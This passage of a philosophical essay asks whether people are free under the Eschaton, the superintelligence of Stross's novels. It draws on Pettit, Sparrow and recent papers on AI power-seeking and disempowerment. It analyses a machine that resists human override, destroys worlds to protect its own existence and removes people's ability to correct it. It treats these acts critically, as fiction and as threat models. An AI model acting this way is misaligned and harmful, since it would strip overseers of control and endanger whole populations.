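David Betz's plan to give every Afghan a mobile phone, which he took from the Festival, is the clearest case of a practical proposal drawn from *Singularity Sky*.

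## Would people be free under such a machine, and would it stay restrained?

The Eschaton leaves most people in the novels almost entirely free, if freedom means that nobody interferes with them. But no one is free if freedom requires that nobody have the power to interfere with them at will, because the Eschaton has that power over everyone. It is harder to say whether the Eschaton will stay restrained, because Stross never explains in the novels why it holds back.

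### Freedom as being left alone

In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people, from positive liberty, which is roughly self-mastery. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper that applies theories of liberty to AI, calls this distinction the predominant way of thinking about freedom today.

The Eschaton restricts negative liberty very little. It forbids one act, which hardly anyone has the means to commit, so most people live under less law from the Eschaton than any human state has ever imposed. The Curator's Office, not the Eschaton, gives a shopkeeper in New Prague good reason to feel unfree. The exceptions are the nine billion people the Eschaton moved and the inhabitants of any planet it destroys, all of whom suffer enormous interference.

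Critics of this view give the example of a slave whose easygoing master never gives an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, so on this view the slave seems to be free. Yet the slave knows the master could start giving orders at any time, and takes care to keep the master in a good mood.

The British philosopher Ian Carter, whom *Digital Domination* cites as a defender of the older view, answers by counting the combinations of actions that a person can carry out together. The slave can insult the master, and can spend tomorrow in peace, but probably can't do both. The master's power has therefore already reduced the slave's negative liberty, in proportion to how likely the master is to use it. If the master would never interfere, whatever the slave did, the slave has lost no negative liberty. By this measure, the Eschaton's subjects lose the combinations that include time travel, along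 with some security if they live near people who might try it.

### Freedom as having no master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a slave is unfree however the master behaves, even if the master is kind and never interferes. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defined freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could otherwise make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to take account of the other's interests and opinions. A tax that voters can repeal therefore interferes with them but does not dominate them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Pettit's contrast between people who are more or less invulnerable to such interference and people who escape it "because the powers that be quite like you".

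Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied this to superintelligence. He began with AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if people were lucky, the computers might keep them as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make such a machine friendly. Sparrow argued that friendliness would not make people free, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. In his view, people under a power are free only if they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

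The Eschaton meets every part of Pettit's definition of domination. It can move or kill whole populations, no court hears appeals against it, and nobody can amend the edict or apply for an exemption. Sparrow also observed that people in another's power have to guess what will displease whoever holds it, and this guessing is part of Rachel's and Martin's jobs.

The edict is narrow, but it blocks the one known way to get rid of the Eschaton, which is to change its past. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing the practical ability to challenge and revise the arrangements that govern AI, with no realistic way to ever regain it. People in the novels still run nearly everything else, but they are disempowered in relation to the Eschaton for as long as its enforcement works.

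Better institutions might not make people free under such a machine. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, defined a bounded superintelligent authority by five conditions. It is far more capable than any human institution, its powers cover a specified subject, human governments keep authority over everything else, humans can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. The Eschaton roughly satisfies the first three conditions and fails the last two. But Rost found that even an authority satisfying all five would dominate people, because their right to dissolve it means little if it can defeat any attempt to do so. Reform can fix a central bank or ministry that has too much power, but it can't remove the gap in ability that causes the domination here.

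Rost also mentions an older standard, the rule of law, which requires laws to be general, public and announced in advance. The edict fits this standard well because it applies to everyone, every colony has a copy in stone, and the Eschaton has never punished anyone under a secret rule. This lets people plan their lives, though it gives them no control over the lawgiver.

### Could domination be acceptable?

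Luck gave the best reply to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), where he pointed out that a perfectly good God would also dominate people, since they could not control or remove such a being. Anyone who agrees with Sparrow should therefore hope that no good God exists, which many people would find hard to accept.

Luck then compared two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity grow rich and decadent, until people decide to protect their luxuries by attacking every alien civilisation that might become a threat. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other intelligent life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, even though humanity is less free in it. Luck concluded that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something could still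 stop them for the right reasons. He compared this to childhood, when parents need some power over their children that the children cannot check.

Luck's argument is persuasive against the idea that domination is always the worst outcome. It does little to defend the Eschaton, because it depends on a dominator that interferes when interference is right. In *Iron Sunrise*, a fleet is on its way to kill eight hundred million innocent people, a close parallel to Luck's example, and the Eschaton does not turn it back.

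*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a more practical reply. It argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without controlling AI systems themselves. The paper draws on the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguished three ways AI could disempower people: by exercising power over them, by undermining their ability to get what they want, or by taking over the main role in deciding humanity's future. When the Eschaton scattered humanity, it exercised power over people and took over the main role in deciding their future. Since then it has mostly done neither, and its cornucopia machines made people better able to get what they want. As Pettit would point out, they have all this only because the Eschaton allows it. But someone choosing where to live would still have good reason to prefer Earth under the Eschaton to the New Republic without it.

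Humans could also dominate the machine. *The Veto Variable* notes in passing that a human power to override an AI at any time, for any reason, is itself arbitrary power over the AI, and would be objectionable if the AI were the kind of being that deserves freedom. Without the edict, the Eschaton would exist at the mercy of every navy with a starship. It has some claim to protection from that, but this does not justify everything it does in its own defence.

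### Moving nine billion people

The Eschaton removed most of the Earth's people without asking anyone's permission. If it had chosen them at random, each with a nine in ten chance of being taken, it would have separated 18 per cent of couples. The New Republic's settlers came mainly from one part of Europe, so the choice was not random and families may have travelled together. Even so, most of the people left behind must have lost nearly everyone they knew.

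The Eschaton's removal of people from Earth can be partly defended. The settlers arrived on habitable planets with machines that could make whatever they needed, and a species with hundreds of worlds can survive the loss of any one of them, as it survives the loss of the planet Moscow. The settlers' descendants have even less reason to complain. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a large enough change in events alters which people are later born. Nobody born in the colonies would have existed if the Eschaton had left Earth alone, so they can hardly say that it made their lives worse.

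None of this justifies moving the original nine billion people without their consent. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient without consent because the patient would die if they waited, but the novels describe no emergency on Earth that required everyone to leave in a day. A machine able to build wormholes to hundreds of planets could have offered people a choice. The defence shows that the Eschaton compensated its victims generously and that many of them might have agreed to go, but not that it was entitled to decide for them.

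### Punishing whole worlds

The Eschaton can claim self-defence and, on some assumptions, the defence of everyone else. If people can overwrite history, a crew that reached the twenty-first century might erase all the colonies. Suppose one violation in a hundred would do this, and there are five hundred colonies of equal size. Destroying one colony to stop a violation would save five on average.

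Theories of justified war generally allow defenders to harm bystanders only if they have no less harmful means and the deaths are a side effect of stopping the attack. Martin's sixteen-microsecond error shows that the Eschaton sometimes has less harmful means. Its supernovas also fail the second condition. The Eschaton reserves them for offences that might spread, so it kills people partly because of what they may have learned, which makes their deaths part of the method rather than a side effect.

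The Eschaton could also be wrong about whom to punish. Fourmilab's review of *Iron Sunrise* notes that the punishment falls on whoever was responsible, or whoever the Eschaton "concluded was responsible". Moscow's own fleet is flying towards the wrong planet because of a similar mistake. Two ambassadors can still recall the fleet, but a supernova is irreversible. Self-defence therefore justifies stopping the violators, by force if sabotage fails, and probably justifies some unavoidable deaths around them, but it does not justify sterilising a region as a precaution.

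### Leaving tyrants in place

The Eschaton destroys planets over time travel but doesn't interfere with the New Republic's secret police. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that outsiders should seldom free a people from its own rulers, because a people that has not won its own freedom will not keep it for long. What happens on Rochard's World partly supports his argument, since many colonists return to the old order after the Festival leaves.

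A machine that removed tyrants would also have to decide which governments are tyrannies and be able to watch them all. Rost describes how an authority's powers can grow through such cases. The authority exceeds its mandate in a crisis, the intervention works, and people approve it afterwards. Pettit, in a passage that Luck quotes, wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the free republic he described. But if such a creature overthrew an emperor, his subjects would still have a master, and it would be much harder to remove than the emperor was.

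The defence works best for ordinary bad government, but it fails for mass murder because the dead cannot win their own freedom. The American philosopher Michael Walzer, who largely accepted Mill's argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), made an exception for massacres. A second rule, against destroying inhabited planets, would have covered both Moscow and New Dresden while leaving every government's domestic affairs alone. The Eschaton also chose where to put the New Republic's founders and who would live beside them, so it is more than a bystander. It does not owe every colony good government, but it had a strong reason to stop the fleet, and no known drawback explains why it did not.

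### Why restraint is surprising

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would develop similar habits, and in 2012 Bostrom gave the argument a more general form. A machine built to cure diseases and one built to make paperclips will both achieve more if nobody switches them off. Both will also resist changes to their goals, since a machine that no longer aims to make paperclips will make fewer of them. Energy, materials, knowledge and greater intelligence are worth acquiring too, because they help with almost any task. Philosophers call such aims convergent instrumental goals: instrumental because they are means to something else, convergent because different final goals lead to them.

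*The Veto Variable* argues that people are an obstacle to a machine even if it doesn't judge them good or bad, because it cannot be sure of achieving its goal while they can override it. The edict fits this argument well, since time travel is humanity's only means of overriding the Eschaton. But the argument does not lead us to expect that the Eschaton would stop there. It left alive ten billion people who could cause it trouble, gave most of them machines that could make almost anything, and let their descendants build starships.

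Two recent papers suggest that restraint may be less strange than it looks. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims: that power would help most agents, that most agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The first doesn't establish the other two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that the machine will lack comparable scruples.

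In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney accepts more of the original argument but shows that agents may want different kinds of power. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table gives the chance of a good outcome for two agents, calculated from Tarsney's general formula.

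| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Makes one outcome three times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes are good, one is bad) | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please (one outcome is good, nine are bad) | 11% | 25% |

The easily pleased agent prefers to rule out the worst case and leave everything else alone. The edict does much the same. A machine content with almost any future in which it exists has no need to manage human affairs, but it has good reason to be ruthless about the one kind of event that could erase it.

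Tarsney adds that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a lot by pursuing it. The Eschaton apparently has such power already, so a more accurate question is why it uses so little of it.

### Three readings of the restraint

The novels support at least three explanations, none of which they confirm. One is indifference. The colonies' region has about a hundred million stars, and people live around only a few hundred of them, so the Eschaton gives up almost nothing by letting them keep their worlds. Yudkowsky argued against this kind of reassurance in a 2024 essay. He noted that the Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and that a man worth $170 billion does not hand over $77 to anyone who asks, though it is about the same share of his fortune. The Eschaton might leave the colonies alone if it is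 easily satisfied, but a machine that always wanted more would take those few hundred stars too.

Indifference explains the Eschaton's later conduct better than its first act. A machine that cared nothing for people would have had no reason to find them habitable planets, or to supply them with cornucopia machines that made them more dangerous to it.

The second explanation is that the Eschaton cares about its ancestors. It says in the edict that it is descended from humans, and an intelligence that grew out of human civilisation might have inherited some human scruples. Thorstad offers a little evidence from real AI. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, on moral grounds. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak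 evidence of how a system would act, but it suggests that a machine trained on human writing need not pursue one goal regardless of the harm.

The supernovas and what happens to Wednesday's family are hard to reconcile with the Eschaton caring about individual people. They fit better with it caring about humanity as a whole. A conservationist who wants a bird species to survive may spread it over many islands and then leave it alone, without trying to save every nest from rats. The Eschaton treats people in a similar way, except that it will also destroy inhabited worlds to protect itself.

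The third explanation is that the Eschaton is cautious about its own past. By Earth's clocks, the first centuries of most colonies came before the Eschaton existed, and a faster-than-light ship from one of them could have reached Earth in time to stop it from coming into existence. It therefore had reason to disturb those worlds as little as possible. It may still have that reason during the novels, because "I exist in your future" could mean that its full development lies ahead. Everything in both novels would then happen in its past, among people it has yet to descend from.

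This reading explains why the Eschaton usually acts on a small scale, such as by putting a tiny error in a ship's software or giving a teenager an errand. It may also explain why the Eschaton let Moscow's destruction stand. The reading is harder to square with the supernovas, which must change history far more than a quiet rescue would. The Eschaton would have to believe that each supernova prevented an even larger change.

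How long the restraint would last depends on which explanation is right. Agents tend to protect their final goals, so a machine that values humanity for its own sake would probably go on doing so. An indifferent machine would leave people alone until it wanted their stars or they got in its way. A cautious one would hold back until its own past was safe. If the danger comes from ships flying in loops, its past may never be safe. If the danger comes from an unfinished origin, the Eschaton's reason for leaving people alone could disappear without anyone noticing.

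### Whom does the edict protect?

A rule can protect the people who live under it or whoever made it. We can tell which it protects by looking at cases where only one of them is in danger.

| Event | Danger to people | Danger to the Eschaton | What the Eschaton does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New Republic's fleet travels into the past | Unpredictable changes to history | Its origin might change | Sabotages the voyage |
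| Someone builds a time-loop computer | Perhaps none | A possible rival | Forbids it |
| The New Republic's police oppress its subjects | Severe | None | Nothing |
| Moscow's warships approach New Dresden | Eight hundred million deaths | None | Does not stop them |
| Moscow's star explodes | The death of a planet | Apparently a violation, by people who want to replace it | Fails to prevent it, then uses Wednesday to gather evidence |

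Apart from its failure at Moscow, the Eschaton acts when it is in danger itself, whether or not people are. Herman helps Wednesday, which contributes to saving New Dresden, but this is only a partial exception because it also exposes the ReMastered, who hope to replace the Eschaton with their own god.

People benefit from the edict because they share the Eschaton's history up to the twenty-first century. A rule that preserves its past also preserves theirs, so no admiral can use time travel to undo their lives. Similarly, the owner of a hydroelectric dam keeps the valley below dry by keeping the dam in repair. But the owner's purpose is not to protect the valley, and the owner might flood it to save the dam.

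This also affects whether the edict will remain the only rule. Rost says a limited authority also expands when impressed legislatures give it more work, or when the boundaries of its subject are too vague to hold. No parliament can delegate anything to the Eschaton, and it has not stretched its ban on causality violation into a ban on starships. But the edict does not forbid people to build a superintelligence with ordinary computers, perhaps because nobody in the novels has come close to building one that could threaten the Eschaton. If somebody did, the Eschaton's concern for its own safety, which led it to make the first rule, would be a reason to add a second, and people would have no more say in it than they had in the first.
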